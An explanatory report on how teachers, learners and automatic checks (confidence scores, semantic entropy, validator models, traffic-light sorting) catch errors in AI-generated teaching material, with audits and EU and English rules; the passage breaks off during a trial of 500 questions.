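# Human oversight of AI-generated educational content: how interfaces show the risk of error, and whether teachers and learners catch it

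## What can go wrong in AI-written teaching material, and who checks it

Human oversight of AI-generated educational content means that teachers, other reviewers or learners check teaching material written by a large language model. A large language model is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to predict the next word, or part of a word. By doing this repeatedly, it can produce fluent prose on almost any school subject, and teachers and software companies now use it to write test questions, comments on essays, explanations and lesson plans. Some of this material is wrong, so many applications include a feature meant to help people catch the errors. An application may sort the output into green (use), amber (check) and red (reject), score it against criteria, or highlight doubtful passages. Some only display a warning that the system can make mistakes.

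*Don't Forget the Teachers* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2025), an interview study with educators and education-technology companies, distinguishes two kinds of harm. Technical harms can be found in a model's outputs alone, while others appear only when a researcher observes students, teachers and software together. An expert can count the wrong questions in a batch from the outputs, but finding out how many of them a teacher lets through requires observing teachers. The study does not list unnoticed errors among these interaction harms, though they seem to belong there.

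### Items, feedback and explanations

An item is one assessment question with everything that belongs to it: the question text, the key (the answer the item records as correct) and, in a multiple-choice item, the distractors, which are the wrong options. Here is an invented item:

Which of these is prime? 21, 27, 29, 31. Key: 29.

A prime is a whole number above 1 that can be divided evenly only by 1 and itself. Both 29 and 31 are prime, but the item treats 31 as a wrong answer, so a quiz program that follows the key will mark a pupil wrong for choosing it. The item looks sound because the question is short, the options are all of a kind, and the keyed answer, 29, is prime.

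The second kind of material is feedback on student work, such as comments on an essay, hints on a half-finished program, or a note on why an answer lost a mark. It has to be right about both the subject and what the student wrote, so a reviewer needs to see the student's work too. The rest is explanations and lesson material, including worked solutions, reading texts, slides, lesson plans and the replies of a tutoring chatbot. These tend to be long, and a page may contain a single false sentence. Reviewers can check an item by comparing its key with their own answer, but an explanation has no key.

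### Hallucination and three other faults

A hallucination is fluent output from a language model that is false, invented, or unsupported by the source it was meant to follow. Researchers draw the boundary in different places. Harvey and colleagues use a narrower definition, "text that is nonsensical, or unfaithful to the provided source input", which fits a summary of a textbook chapter better than an answer the model gives with no source in front of it. Delikoura, Fung and Hui (2025), in *From Superficial Outputs to Superficial Learning*, a review of 70 studies of language models in education, count any output that departs from the facts or misreads the context of the request. They list four types:

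- intrinsic hallucinations, which come from gaps in what the model has learned;
- extrinsic ones, which come from misreading the prompt or an accompanying image;
- amalgamated ones, which merge several facts into a distorted one;
- non-factual ones, which flatly contradict established facts.

The types overlap because two are defined by their cause and two by the resulting text. The cause hardly matters to someone reading a worksheet, who sees only the text.

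Suppose the model adds an explanation to the prime-number item: "31 is not prime, because 3 × 11 = 31." This is a hallucination, and a reviewer can find it by checking the statement. If the model wrote that the class textbook lists all the primes up to 50 on page 12, and page 12 has no such list, that would also be a hallucination, even though every number involved might be right. The reviewer would need the book to find this error.

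A wrong key is an error in which option the item records as correct, and it can occur even when every sentence in the item is true. If 31 is changed to 33, the invented item has only one correct answer, 29. Suppose the program then prompts the model for the position of the correct option. The model outputs "3", counting from one, but the program counts from zero and stores 33. The software will mark every student who chooses 29 wrong. A wrong key can also come from a false calculation, in which case the item contains a hallucination as well. In both cases, a reviewer finds the wrong key by solving the question before looking at the key.

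That check does not find a second correct option. A teacher who solves the original item, gets 29, sees that the key is also 29 and moves on has confirmed the key but missed the fault. To find it, the teacher has to confirm that each distractor is wrong, which for four options is roughly four times the work. Searching for hallucinations would not help much either, because the item contains no false sentence.

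The last fault is content that is true but outside the syllabus. An example is the corrected item, with 33 in place of 31, given to a class that has not yet studied prime numbers. A mathematician or a second computer program would pass it because the mathematics is correct. Only someone who knows what the class has covered, usually the teacher, can see the problem. This is a reason to be cautious about automatic checks that look only at an item's text.

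### Before release and at the point of use

People can intervene at two stages. In oversight before release, a teacher or other reviewer checks the material before learners see it. In oversight at the point of use, only the learner using the material can notice an error.

Checking material before release has several advantages. The reviewer usually knows the subject, can consult a book, and can easily discard an item. One careful reading also protects everyone who will use the worksheet, but an error the teacher misses reaches the whole class. With some products, a teacher cannot check the material first. A chatbot's reply, for example, goes to the learner as soon as the model produces it. Of the six education-technology companies in the interviews by Harvey and colleagues, three had or were developing live chat and two had or were developing live feedback.

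Checking the material is harder for learners because it takes the knowledge that the material is supposed to teach. Suppose three pupils meet the invented item in an automatically marked quiz. One picks 29, gets the mark and notices nothing wrong. Another picks 31, loses the mark and is likely to conclude that 31 has a divisor she overlooked. The third, who needs the exercise least, knows her primes well enough to see that both answers are right.

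Delikoura and colleagues argue more generally that students may mistake fluent language for reliable information, especially when they lack the skills to tell an authoritative statement from a plausible false one. They offer this as background to their review, so it is better read as a reason to expect this problem than as a measurement of it. There is at least one exception, because students can be well placed to catch errors about their own work, even if not errors about the subject. If feedback says an essay omits the date of a battle when the student included it, the student is well placed to notice, perhaps better placed than a teacher with thirty essays to read.

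Teachers do not always know the subject well. Some teach outside their specialism, and most are short of time. The difference between oversight by teachers and oversight by learners is therefore one of degree, and experiments are needed to measure it.

### Misses, false alarms and reliance

Whoever does the checking, the output is either right or wrong and the person either accepts it or rejects it. That gives four outcomes.

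| | The output is right | The output is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The person accepts it | Sound material goes into use | Miss (over-reliance) |
| The person rejects it | False alarm (under-reliance) | The person catches the error |

A miss is an error that a checker lets through, and a false alarm is correct material that a checker treats as wrong. The checker can be a person or a program. Over-reliance means that a person accepts wrong AI output, and under-reliance means that a person rejects correct AI output. A teacher who rewords the question but doesn't change 31 to 33 has edited the item and still missed the error, so counting edits is a poor substitute for counting errors caught.

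Studies need to report misses and false alarms separately because overall accuracy can hide the difference between them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model writes 100 items and 10 of them are wrong. The base rate, meaning the share of outputs that are wrong before any checking, is then 10 per cent. One teacher reads all 100, catches six of the ten errors and rejects nine of the 90 sound items, so 87 of her judgements are correct. A colleague who accepts the whole batch unread is correct on 90 but catches no errors. Yet the first teacher's pupils meet four errors in 85 items, while the colleague's pupils meet ten in 100. Losing nine good items matters little when the model can write nine more in seconds, but rejecting a correct explanation may do more harm to a learner.

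Automation bias is the tendency to give a machine's suggestion more weight than one's own check of the evidence supports. It is only one possible cause of missed errors. The teacher who confirmed that 29 is prime and passed the item without looking at 31 may have shown automation bias, having checked one option and trusted the software for the other three. A teacher who tests all the options but makes an arithmetic mistake can also miss the error, without trusting the software too much. Counting missed errors doesn't distinguish these cases, but an experiment can try to, for instance by comparing people who see the machine's answer with people who do not.

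Designers try to reduce misses with warning signals. A warning signal is any automatic measure shown to a user as a sign that output may be wrong, such as a confidence score. A flag is a mark on one particular output or passage that tells the user to check it. Either may come from a validator, a second model or program that judges what the first has written. When the signal is a number, its usefulness depends heavily on calibration, the match between stated confidence and the share of outputs that are correct at that confidence. If a well-calibrated system attaches 90 per cent confidence to 200 items, about 180 of them should be right. A validator can miss errors and raise false alarms, and a person who trusts it may check unflagged material less carefully.

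### What the rules ask for

In the European Union, the main law is the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, which places its most detailed duties on systems it classes as high-risk. Article 14 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, requires providers (the organisations that develop a system or put it on the market) to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stay aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name.

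Whether these requirements apply to a worksheet depends on how the AI system that produced it is classified. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) cover the four educational uses on the Act's high-risk list: deciding on admission or placement, evaluating learning outcomes, assessing the level of education a person will receive, and monitoring students for prohibited behaviour during tests. The Commission reads "evaluating learning outcomes" to mean summative assessment, which leads to a grade or qualification. Systems that only give feedback, adapt the difficulty of exercises or tutor students are not covered.

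The European Commission's *Education and vocational training* help page gives examples of AI tools that are high-risk and tools that are exempt. Software that proposes grades for tests counting towards a final mark is high-risk. So is a learning assistant whose end-of-unit reports a teacher later uses in grading, even though its feedback also supports everyday learning. A program that checks a teacher's finished exam for ambiguous wording is exempt, because the exam's core content does not change and the teacher remains responsible for it. Another exemption covers a tool that suggests questions for an educator preparing to assess a student's readiness for a course.

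None of the Commission's examples covers a tool that writes worksheets or lessons. Such a tool appears to fall outside the high-risk class, because writing a practice question doesn't evaluate anyone. Article 14 would then impose no duty when an invented item appears on a practice sheet, but it would apply to software that used the same item to set a final grade. A tool that writes a whole graded exam is harder to classify, because the Commission's reason for exempting the exam checker does not apply to software that supplies the content. On the web page for *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), the Commission says its examples may be revised and are not exhaustive. Secure Privacy, a software vendor, reported that the final version was due by the end of 2026.

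According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard's reading of the draft, human involvement cannot change a system's intended purpose, so it does not affect how the system is classified. Human oversight is a duty for systems already in the high-risk class. A company therefore cannot take a grading tool out of that class merely by having a teacher approve every grade.

The high-risk duties do not apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law of 8 July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, including education. The legislators said they did this because technical standards and national authorities were not ready in time. Systems already on the market by the new date must comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August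 2030 regardless.

One duty already applies to worksheet software. Article 4 requires providers and deployers, such as schools that use a system, to take measures to support AI literacy among the staff who work with it. The same amendment softened this duty, which previously required them to ensure a sufficient level of literacy. Under the new text, they need not guarantee any particular level in any individual.

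In England, the Department for Education publishes *Generative AI*, a set of product safety standards for generative AI in schools and colleges, last updated on 19 January 2026. The standards are guidance, mainly for developers and suppliers. Suppliers should back their claims with robust evidence, test with a realistic range of users, assess risks and run a complaints procedure. Products for teachers and learners should not mislead or portray "absolute, or unjustified confidence". Learner-facing products should also avoid statements such as "I think", which suggest a person behind the text, so designers need other wording to express doubt. These products should normally hold back a full solution until the learner has made a genuine attempt. The department intends this to protect thinking skills, but it may also help pupils catch errors, since a pupil who has already worked out that 31 is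 prime can compare that result with the answer key.

The standards do not separately require factual accuracy, and they do not require a teacher to approve material before pupils see it. The closest they come is to expect that a product "should consistently perform as intended". A school could perhaps cite this against a quiz tool that kept producing questions with two right answers.

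## Tests of the material alone: how often it is wrong and whether automatic signals find the errors

Neither the European rules nor the English standards set a maximum error rate for teaching material. Figures on error rates come from audits, in which experts read a batch of output and count the errors. An audit gives the base rate of errors, which largely determines what share of warning flags mark real errors.

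### Expert audits

In January 2024, 70 students on an introductory statistics course at the University of Munich took an online mock exam of 38 exercises. GPT-4 wrote feedback on each answer, using the task, the lecturer's solution and the marking guidelines. Herklotz, Ippisch and Haensch (2025), in *Can We Trust LLMs as a Tutor for Our Students?*, audited all 2,389 pieces of feedback. One of them, who also marks the real exam, read every piece, and a colleague checked the errors this reader had marked. They counted anything that might confuse or mislead a first-term student as an error. By this broad standard, 167 pieces (7 per cent) contained at least one error, even though GPT-4 was given the correct solutions.

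Thirteen exercises produced no errors, while two recurring mistakes accounted for 64 of the 167. In one exercise, the model kept using an old table after the exam had introduced a new one. In another, the feedback treated a variable that recorded only whether a household had children as the number of children. Feedback on wrong answers contained 137 of the errors. About 11 per cent of this feedback was faulty, compared with under 3 per cent of the feedback on right answers, so faulty explanations went more often to the students who most needed help.

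Herklotz and colleagues divide the errors into ones students can easily spot and convincing but wrong explanations. If a student wrote that spending rises by 0.3021 euros and the feedback "corrected" this to 30 cents, the student will probably see that the answer was right. A student who reads a fluent but wrong account of ordinal variables (those whose categories have an order, such as school grades) may learn it. The researchers expected the second kind of error to do more harm. They did not count the errors of each kind, and they judged what students would notice without testing it. Their counts of particular mistakes give only a rough idea of the split. The euro mistake occurred ten times, and misleading accounts of ordinal variables eight times. They class ignored task information as easy to spot, which would cover the 34 comments based on the wrong table, though a student who was unsure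 about quartiles might well accept those too.

Students are probably also less likely to catch an error when the feedback approves a wrong answer. *Beyond Correctness*, a follow-up study by Ippisch, Herklotz and colleagues (2025), cites earlier research in which students found such feedback harder to detect. This is plausible, since a student who has just been told she is right has little reason to object. The follow-up also notes that Microsoft withdrew GPT-4 from Azure, its cloud platform, in June 2025, so the 7 per cent figure describes a model that few schools would use now.

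AlGhamdi (2026), in *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System*, tested a newer model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It graded handwritten exams from a computer graphics course in Saudi Arabia and commented on each answer. AlGhamdi, who taught the course, then judged 400 comments on 20 exam papers. He found 380 accurate (95 per cent), 13 partly accurate and 7 wrong (1.8 per cent). Six of the wrong comments were among the 20 on the exam's one drawing question, and the seventh was among the 380 on the other questions.

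The Munich figure of 7 per cent includes feedback that was merely misleading, so it is fairer to compare it with the 5 per cent of AlGhamdi's comments that were wrong or only partly accurate than with the 1.8 per cent. The courses, languages and tasks also differed, and AlGhamdi judged the comments alone, so the two audits don't show that the error rate fell. The concentration of errors in drawings is probably more useful than either rate, because teachers can use it to decide where to look.

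In *VeriMath* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), mathematics educators reviewed AI-generated assessment items for the Vietnamese Grade 12 curriculum without knowing which model had written each one. They judged 95.5 per cent of the 44 items from one model mathematically correct, and 93.6 per cent of the 39 from another. Only about 56 per cent of each set was ready for use, because an item also had to match the syllabus, have the right difficulty and be clear. Reviewers marked "invalid problem statement" 14 times and "wrong answer" only twice, so a teacher who checks only the answer key would miss most of the problems they found. Both models, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b, are small, with downloadable weights, and the leading models would probably do better.

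Older audits found much higher rates. *On Assessing the Faithfulness of LLM-generated Feedback on Student Assignments* (Jia, Cui and colleagues, 2024) found hallucinations in 23.5 per cent of the feedback content a GPT-4 system wrote on software project reports. Error rates seem to have fallen since then, but no audit covered here repeats an earlier one with a newer model on the same material, which would be the clearest test.

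### Token probabilities and stated confidence

Experts cannot read everything, so designers look for measures that a computer can calculate for each output. Those that need the fewest resources use the model's own confidence.

Before a language model outputs a token (a word or part of a word), it computes a probability for every token that could come next. In *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?*, Vasquez Ferrer, Turgut and colleagues (2026) used these probabilities to score a model's confidence in its grading. They gave the model a question, a student's answer and one point from a marking scheme, and asked it to output "yes" or "no" for whether the answer earned the point. From the 20 most probable tokens at that position, they added up the probabilities of all spellings of "yes", such as "Yes" and "YES", and did the same for "no". If the model output "yes" and the total for "yes" was 0.93, the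 confidence was 0.93.

This works well when the output is one word. An explanation has hundreds of tokens, so a program has to combine their probabilities, for example by averaging them, and the result partly measures the choice of words. "31 is prime" and "31 has no divisors except 1 and itself" are both good continuations and share the probability, so a model can give tokens low probabilities even when every likely continuation is true. *Self-Attention as Transport* (2026) makes this point about paraphrases of a correct answer. Companies also limit access to the probabilities.

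Stated confidence is simpler, because the prompt just asks the model for a number along with its answer. Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues asked for a whole number from 1 to 10 and rescaled it to between 0 and 1. The model produces this number the same way as the rest of its text, so it may not match how often the model is right. The two methods can also be combined. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a program that reads the probabilities of all ten digits the model might output as its confidence and takes a weighted average.

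### Calibration, and why it is not enough

Expected calibration error is the average gap between a model's stated confidence and its actual accuracy, and it is zero for a perfectly calibrated model. In an invented example, a model answers 100 questions. It gives 80 of its answers 90 per cent confidence, but only 60 of them (75 per cent) are right, so its confidence is 15 percentage points too high. It gives the other 20 answers 60 per cent confidence, and 11 of them (55 per cent) are right, a gap of 5 points. Weighting each gap by the group's share of the answers gives an expected calibration error of 0.8 × 15 + 0.2 × 5 = 13 points.

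A calibrated signal can still be useless for finding errors. In the example, where 71 of the 100 answers are right, a model that attached 71 per cent confidence to every answer would have zero calibration error, but its scores would not show a reviewer which answers to check. Researchers therefore also report how well a signal ranks answers. The usual measure, AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer is scored as more doubtful than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

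Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues tested seven open-weight models on student answers in chemistry, general science and electronics. The models' verdicts were right about 70 to 78 per cent of the time. Stated confidence had the lowest calibration error, averaging about 17 points, compared with about 23 for both token probabilities and agreement among repeated answers. All three signals were weak at ranking correct verdicts above wrong ones. For the larger models, AUC was between 0.61 and 0.64 for stated confidence and between 0.62 and 0.66 for token probabilities.

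The study also examined what share of verdicts a school could accept automatically while keeping errors to 10 per cent. Using the larger models' stated confidence, a school could accept 31 per cent in general science, 17 per cent in electronics and 4 per cent in chemistry. One reason the shares were not higher is that 86 per cent of the stated and token-based scores were above 0.8. Flagging everything below 0.5 would therefore flag very little, so a threshold has to be based on the scores that a particular model produces.

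Calibration may not carry over to new material either. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors* tested a score that combined repeated answers with stated confidence. Its calibration error was about 18 points on questions like those used in training and 31 on unfamiliar ones. Extra training cut these errors to about 10 and 18 points. A company that tested its confidence scores on general science questions would therefore need to test them again on, for example, a national history syllabus.

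### Agreement among repeated answers

Language models usually choose each token partly at random, so the same question can get different answers. A program can ask the question several times and measure how much the answers agree. The rationale, according to *HalluScan* (2026), is that correct answers tend to be more stable than invented ones.

In the simplest version the program counts votes. If four of five runs output "yes", the confidence is 0.8. Counting works for a verdict or a multiple-choice option, but two explanations can have the same meaning and hardly a word in common. Semantic entropy deals with this by grouping answers by meaning before it measures their spread. The steps are as follows:

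1. The program sends the same prompt to the model several times, often ten.
2. A second program or model groups the answers that mean the same thing. One common test is whether each answer follows logically from the other.
3. The program computes each group's share of the answers, *p*.
4. It multiplies each share by its natural logarithm, adds up the results and reverses the sign: entropy = −Σ *p* log *p*.

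The invented prime-number item has 29 as its key, although 31 is also prime. If seven of ten runs give 29, in various wordings, and three give 31, the shares are 0.7 and 0.3 and the entropy is about 0.61. For ten runs, entropy ranges from zero, when all the answers have the same meaning, to about 2.30, when each has a different meaning. Here the score of 0.61 would be a useful warning. If all ten runs gave 29, the score would be zero and the fault would go undetected.

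Iyer, Ravikiran and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Transparent AI Grading*, tested whether semantic entropy tracks disagreement between two human markers on 2,750 short answers by school students. GPT-4 wrote six brief justifications for a mark on each answer, and the entropy measured how much these differed in meaning. Average entropy rose from 0.42 where the markers roughly agreed to 0.84 where they were far apart, but the AUC for picking out strong disagreement was only 0.60. Entropy was somewhat related to disagreement in biology and English, but not in science. In one science example, the justifications were all alike and the entropy was zero, although the markers had disagreed. The study did not test whether entropy finds wrong marks, which is a related but different task.

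Tests with newer models have been no more encouraging. *From Tokens to Semantics* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 signals on seven sets of questions, mostly general knowledge and finance. With GPT-5.4, standard semantic entropy had AUCs from 0.48 to 0.62. A signal that combined token probabilities across ten or more runs did better on all seven, with AUCs from 0.56 to 0.81. No signal was best in every test, and several of the top scores were within the margin of error of a rival's.

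### Why repetition cannot reveal a stable error

Each time a program repeats a question to a model, it samples from the same set of probabilities, so agreement between the answers shows how consistently the model answers. If a model gives a particular wrong answer 98 per cent of the time, ten runs will all give that answer in about 82 per cent of trials (0.98 to the tenth power). A thousand runs would measure the 98 per cent more precisely but would add no information about whether the answer is true.

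Taking the most common answer can therefore help or harm. If a model is right 60 per cent of the time on a question, the most common answer over many runs will almost always be right, but if it is right 40 per cent of the time and gives the same wrong answer the other 60 per cent, the most common answer will almost always be wrong. In an early experiment described by The Hechinger Report, Zachary Pardos and Shreya Bhandari asked ChatGPT to solve mathematics problems ten times each and took the most common answer. In their 2024 paper, the error rate fell from 25 per cent to zero in basic algebra and from 47 to 2 per cent in intermediate algebra. In statistics it fell only from 29 to 13 per cent, because the most common answer to the remaining problems was wrong.

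Stable errors are common. In the grading tests by Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues, all five runs agreed on 89.5 per cent of the verdicts, but no more than about 78 per cent of verdicts were right. Even if every split vote had produced a wrong verdict, more than one in ten of the unanimous verdicts must also have been wrong. Pawar and colleagues measured how often all the sampled answers had the same meaning when a model hallucinated. The figure ranged from 39 per cent on ambiguous general-knowledge questions to 99 per cent on summaries of financial texts. In these cases standard semantic entropy is zero, the same score that a consistently correct answer gets. The later section on learners describes a physics question to which GPT-5.1 gave the same wrong answer in all 100 trials.

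Estimates of how often errors repeat across runs vary a good deal with the model and the definition. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) found that a small model, LLaMA3-8B, gave identical wording in all ten runs for about 12 per cent of its hallucinations on a reading test, a stricter condition than identical meaning. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) looked only at errors that models had assigned high probability, and found that more than 68 per cent of these persisted through ten runs. Within the high-confidence answers, agreement between runs separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.52 to 0.54, barely better than guessing.

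AlGhamdi's study contains a classroom example, which concerns marks rather than comments. Claude graded the same 15 papers twice, a week apart. The two sets of totals correlated at 0.96, and their means differed by 0.18 marks out of 20. But the first run averaged 1.18 marks higher than the teacher's grading, and the second was higher still. A department that tested the software only by running it twice would have found excellent consistency and missed the bias.

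Token probabilities can reveal some errors that a model consistently repeats, because the model may still give appreciable probability to other answers. But this signal is unreliable. In tests by Pawar and colleagues, between 21 and 56 per cent of the hallucinations that kept the same meaning across repeated answers, depending on the question set, had lower token uncertainty than a typical sound answer. To find the errors that token probabilities miss, a checker needs an outside source, such as a different model, a calculation or a trusted text.

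### A validator's verdict

A validator usually works from a list of criteria and returns a verdict, a score or a description of the fault. Designs differ in how independent the validator is of the model that wrote the output. In VeriMath, the same model writes an item and then, under a different prompt, acts as a strict mathematics teacher and passes or fails it. If the item fails, the model revises it using the description of the fault. The program accepts an item after three passes in a row and discards it after three unsuccessful repairs.

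This procedure can find faults like the one in the prime-number item. Nguyen and colleagues describe a question asking where a curve has a slope of −3. The recorded answer was −4, but the validator found that 4 was also correct and rejected the item. The revised question required *x* to be negative and then passed three times.

Even so, the pipeline accepted 47 of 50 requested items from each model, and human experts found errors in about 5 per cent of those they reviewed. The three passes come from one validator model reading the same text three times, and an error it misses once it will tend to miss again. They are therefore weaker evidence than three independent checks, which would let through fewer than one error in a hundred if each missed one error in five. The study did not compare results with and without the validator, so it does not show how many errors the procedure removed.

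Checking items with a different model makes the check more independent, but the models may disagree, and it is then unclear which is right. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *The Architect, the Adversary, and the Judge*, generated English items for US schools and scored them with a commercial validator. In the final run of 9,074 items, 97.8 per cent passed. The researchers then gave a sample to three other models. Of 100 fill-in-the-blank items, the commercial validator had passed 96, while the other models accepted 67, 87 and 99 per cent. Agreement with the commercial validator, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement, was about 0.13 after adjusting for how rarely items failed. The validator also changed its verdict on about 6 per cent of multiple-choice items when it scored them again. No human expert or student checked the items, so the true error rate is unknown.

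Much of the disagreement concerned answers missing from the key. A fill-in-the-blank item needs a list of every acceptable word, and a validator can test each word on the list but has to think of the missing ones itself. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, an overlapping team, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), added wrong answers to answer lists and removed correct ones. Reviewing models detected the wrong additions six to seven times as often as the omissions. The models in these tests answered without reasoning step by step, and reasoning did help them write complete lists when a simple rule defined what belonged. A validator that tests every option for divisors should therefore notice that the prime-number key omits 31, but no such rule gives every adjective that fits a gap in a sentence.

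Stronger models have probably made validators better. *Evaluating LLMs at Detecting Errors in LLM Responses* (Kamoi, Das and colleagues, 2024) found that GPT-4 and Claude 3 missed a large share of errors, including errors in mathematics problems that models had written, and that majority voting did not help. *From Small to Large* (2026) describes an audit in which Claude Opus 5.5 checked the keys of 612 medical exam questions, most of them chosen because other models had disagreed with one another or with the key. It raised 136 flags. A second reviewer, told to defend the published key, still rejected it in 125 cases. Among the 60 confirmed flags on questions where the leading models disagreed, only four were for plainly wrong keys. Another 15 were for an equally defensible alternative answer and 39 were for ambiguity, which solving the question once does not reveal. Clinicians have not yet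 reviewed the audit, so it is not known how many of the flags are right.

Comparing several models' answers with an answer key is also an easy way to find possible errors in the key. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) manually reviewed every multiple-choice statistics question for which at most one model's answer matched the key, and found two wrong answers in the key to a human-written school exam. The other questions reviewed were hard, depended on an image or referred to another question, so a person still had to decide whether the key or the models were wrong.

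### A check against a source text

When a model's output is supposed to follow a source, such as a textbook chapter or a student's essay, a program can compare the two. Jia and colleagues describe three ways to do this. An entailment model estimates whether the source supports a given sentence of the output, contradicts it or does neither. A question-answering check generates questions from the output, answers them once from the output and once from the source, and compares the answers. The third method prompts a general language model to judge whether the output is faithful to the source.

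Unlike repetition, these methods can find an error that the model makes every time. If feedback says that a project report has no test plan when it has one, the feedback contradicts the report however often the model repeats the claim. The best method Jia and colleagues tried on 1,430 sentences of feedback was a version of ChatGPT that they had trained further for the task. Its F1 score, which combines the share of errors found with the share of flags that were correct, was about 72 per cent. The result is from 2024 and an older model.

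A source check depends on the quality of the source. The euro mistake in the Munich exam arose because the lecturer's solution gave the answer as "30 cents". The faulty feedback matched that solution, so a program comparing the two would probably have passed it. A source check is also unreliable for true statements that the source doesn't contain, such as a helpful extra example. Many practice questions have no source text to check against.

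### What a flag is worth when errors are rare

The value of flags depends on how often the items are wrong, whatever produces the flags. In an invented example, a model writes 200 items, of which 5 per cent are wrong, and a signal flags 80 per cent of the wrong items and 10 per cent of the right ones. The signal therefore flags 8 of the 10 wrong items and 19 of the 190 right ones. The reviewer sees 27 flags, of which 8 mark real errors, and 2 errors go unflagged. The right-hand column repeats the calculation for a model that gets 1 per cent of items wrong. Its fractional counts are averages over many such batches.

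| | 5% of items wrong | 1% of items wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong items | 10 | 2 |
| Wrong items flagged | 8 | 1.6 |
| Right items flagged | 19 | 19.8 |
| All flags | 27 | 21.4 |
| Share of flags that are real | 30% | 7% |
| Wrong items without a flag | 2 | 0.4 |

The signal is equally good in both columns, but its flags become less reliable when there are fewer errors to find and just as many chances for a false alarm. The reviewer checks about a fifth fewer flags (21 instead of 27) but finds four-fifths fewer errors. At a 1 per cent error rate, a teacher checks about 13 flagged items for each real error and could reasonably come to expect the next flag to be false.

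For a designer, this makes reducing false alarms the priority. If the signal in the right-hand column caught every error, the share of flags that mark real errors would rise only from 7 to 9 per cent. If it still caught the same share of errors but flagged 1 per cent of right items rather than 10, that figure would rise to about 45 per cent. Pawar and colleagues report how many hallucinations each signal finds when it may flag only a fixed share of sound answers, from 1 to 15 per cent, which is more useful to a reviewer than an AUC.

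Chen, Lin and colleagues found something close to the invented case when they trained a smaller open model to imitate the commercial validator. About 7 per cent of the test items were failures by the validator's standard. The first version caught 8 per cent of these failures, and 56 per cent of its flags were correct. A later version flagged many more items and caught 63 per cent of the failures, but only 15 per cent of its flags were correct. That works out at about 150 correct flags out of roughly 1,000 on the 3,593 test verdicts.

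The base rate of errors also affects how to read published scores. In the test by Jia and colleagues, about 29 per cent of the sentences contained hallucinations. If their best method found 72 per cent of these and 72 per cent of its flags were correct, it must also have flagged about 11 per cent of the sentences without hallucinations. On feedback in which only 5 per cent of sentences were wrong, about one in four of the method's flags would be correct.

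This assumes that a signal will still catch 80 per cent of errors as models improve, which may be optimistic. Designers can already remove many unstable errors before anyone sees them, by having the model answer several times and keeping the most common answer. A larger share of the remaining errors would then be stable, so a signal based on agreement between answers would catch fewer of them.

A reviewer also cannot easily find out how many errors go unflagged. In the 5 per cent example, 2 of the 173 unflagged items are wrong. A teacher who carefully read 20 of these items, chosen at random, would have about a 78 per cent chance of finding neither error, and might conclude that the unflagged material had no errors.

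## Interfaces that sort AI-written questions into green, amber and red

A model can write several hundred questions in an afternoon, and few departments have a lecturer with time to read them all. Traffic-light sorting reduces the number that need reading. A program applies fixed rules to mark each question green (use), amber (check) or red (reject), and in the simplest version the teacher reads only the amber ones. The main risk is that the program marks a faulty question green, because no one reads it before it reaches students.

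*Explainability and Certification of AI-Generated Educational Assessments* (Yaacoub, Assaghir and Kar, 2026) gives the fullest description of such a system, with yellow as the middle colour instead of amber.

### How an item gets its colour

The rules mostly concern the kind of thinking a question demands. Teachers often describe this with Bloom's taxonomy, whose six levels run from remembering facts, through applying and analysing them, to creating something new. Another scheme, SOLO, grades how complex the structure of a student's answer has to be. A course that promises to teach analysis should not test only memory, and the bodies that accredit courses want evidence that it doesn't. The system gathers this evidence in three steps:

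1. The model that writes the item also states the intended level and explains why the question belongs there.
2. A separate classifier, trained on questions already labelled by level, predicts the level for itself and attaches a confidence score between 0 and 1.
3. The program highlights the words that most influenced the classifier. One way to find them is to alter the text slightly, again and again, and measure how far the prediction moves. Words such as "compare" or "justify" ought to matter more than the length of the question.

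The colour then follows from these conditions:

| | Green | Amber | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier's confidence | 0.90 or more | 0.60 to 0.89 | Below 0.60 |
| Model's explanation | Complete | Incomplete or unconvincing | Contradicts the question or its distractors |
| Highlighted words | Fit the intended level | Suggest reliance on superficial cues | Irrelevant or misleading |
| Bias or ethical concerns | None | Minor | Unacceptable |

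An item is also amber if the model and the classifier disagree about its level. Green items go straight into the institution's item bank, marked "certified". Instructors review the amber ones, and the system discards or rewrites the red ones. Yaacoub and colleagues describe the thresholds as illustrative and don't specify how a program should decide that an explanation is unconvincing.

### The trial on 500 questions

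For the trial, a model wrote 500 multiple-choice questions on computer science topics such as operating systems, databases and networking. Under the rules, 198 were green (39.6 per cent), 215 amber (43.0 per cent) and 87 red (17.4 per cent). Elsewhere, Yaacoub and colleagues put the automatically certified share at 42 per cent. That figure may include all 214 questions (42.8 per cent) that scored 0.90 or more, although some of these failed another condition.

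The classifier's score determined the colour of nearly all 500 items. On the score alone, 214 would have been green, 203 amber and 83 red. If the other conditions, based on explanations, highlighted words and bias checks, can only lower an item's colour, as the rules imply, they did so for between 16 and 20 items.

Instructors then reviewed 100 of the amber items. They approved 38 unchanged, approved 41 after minor edits and rejected 21. If the rest were similar, about 45 of the 215 amber items were unusable and another 88 needed editing, so the review was clearly worthwhile. One item had a distractor that was also correct, the same fault as in the invented prime-number item. The classifier had given unusual weight to the distractor's words, and the reviewers found and corrected the fault. The model had generated another item as an "analyse" question, but the classifier predicted "apply",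 and the reviewers agreed with the classifier.

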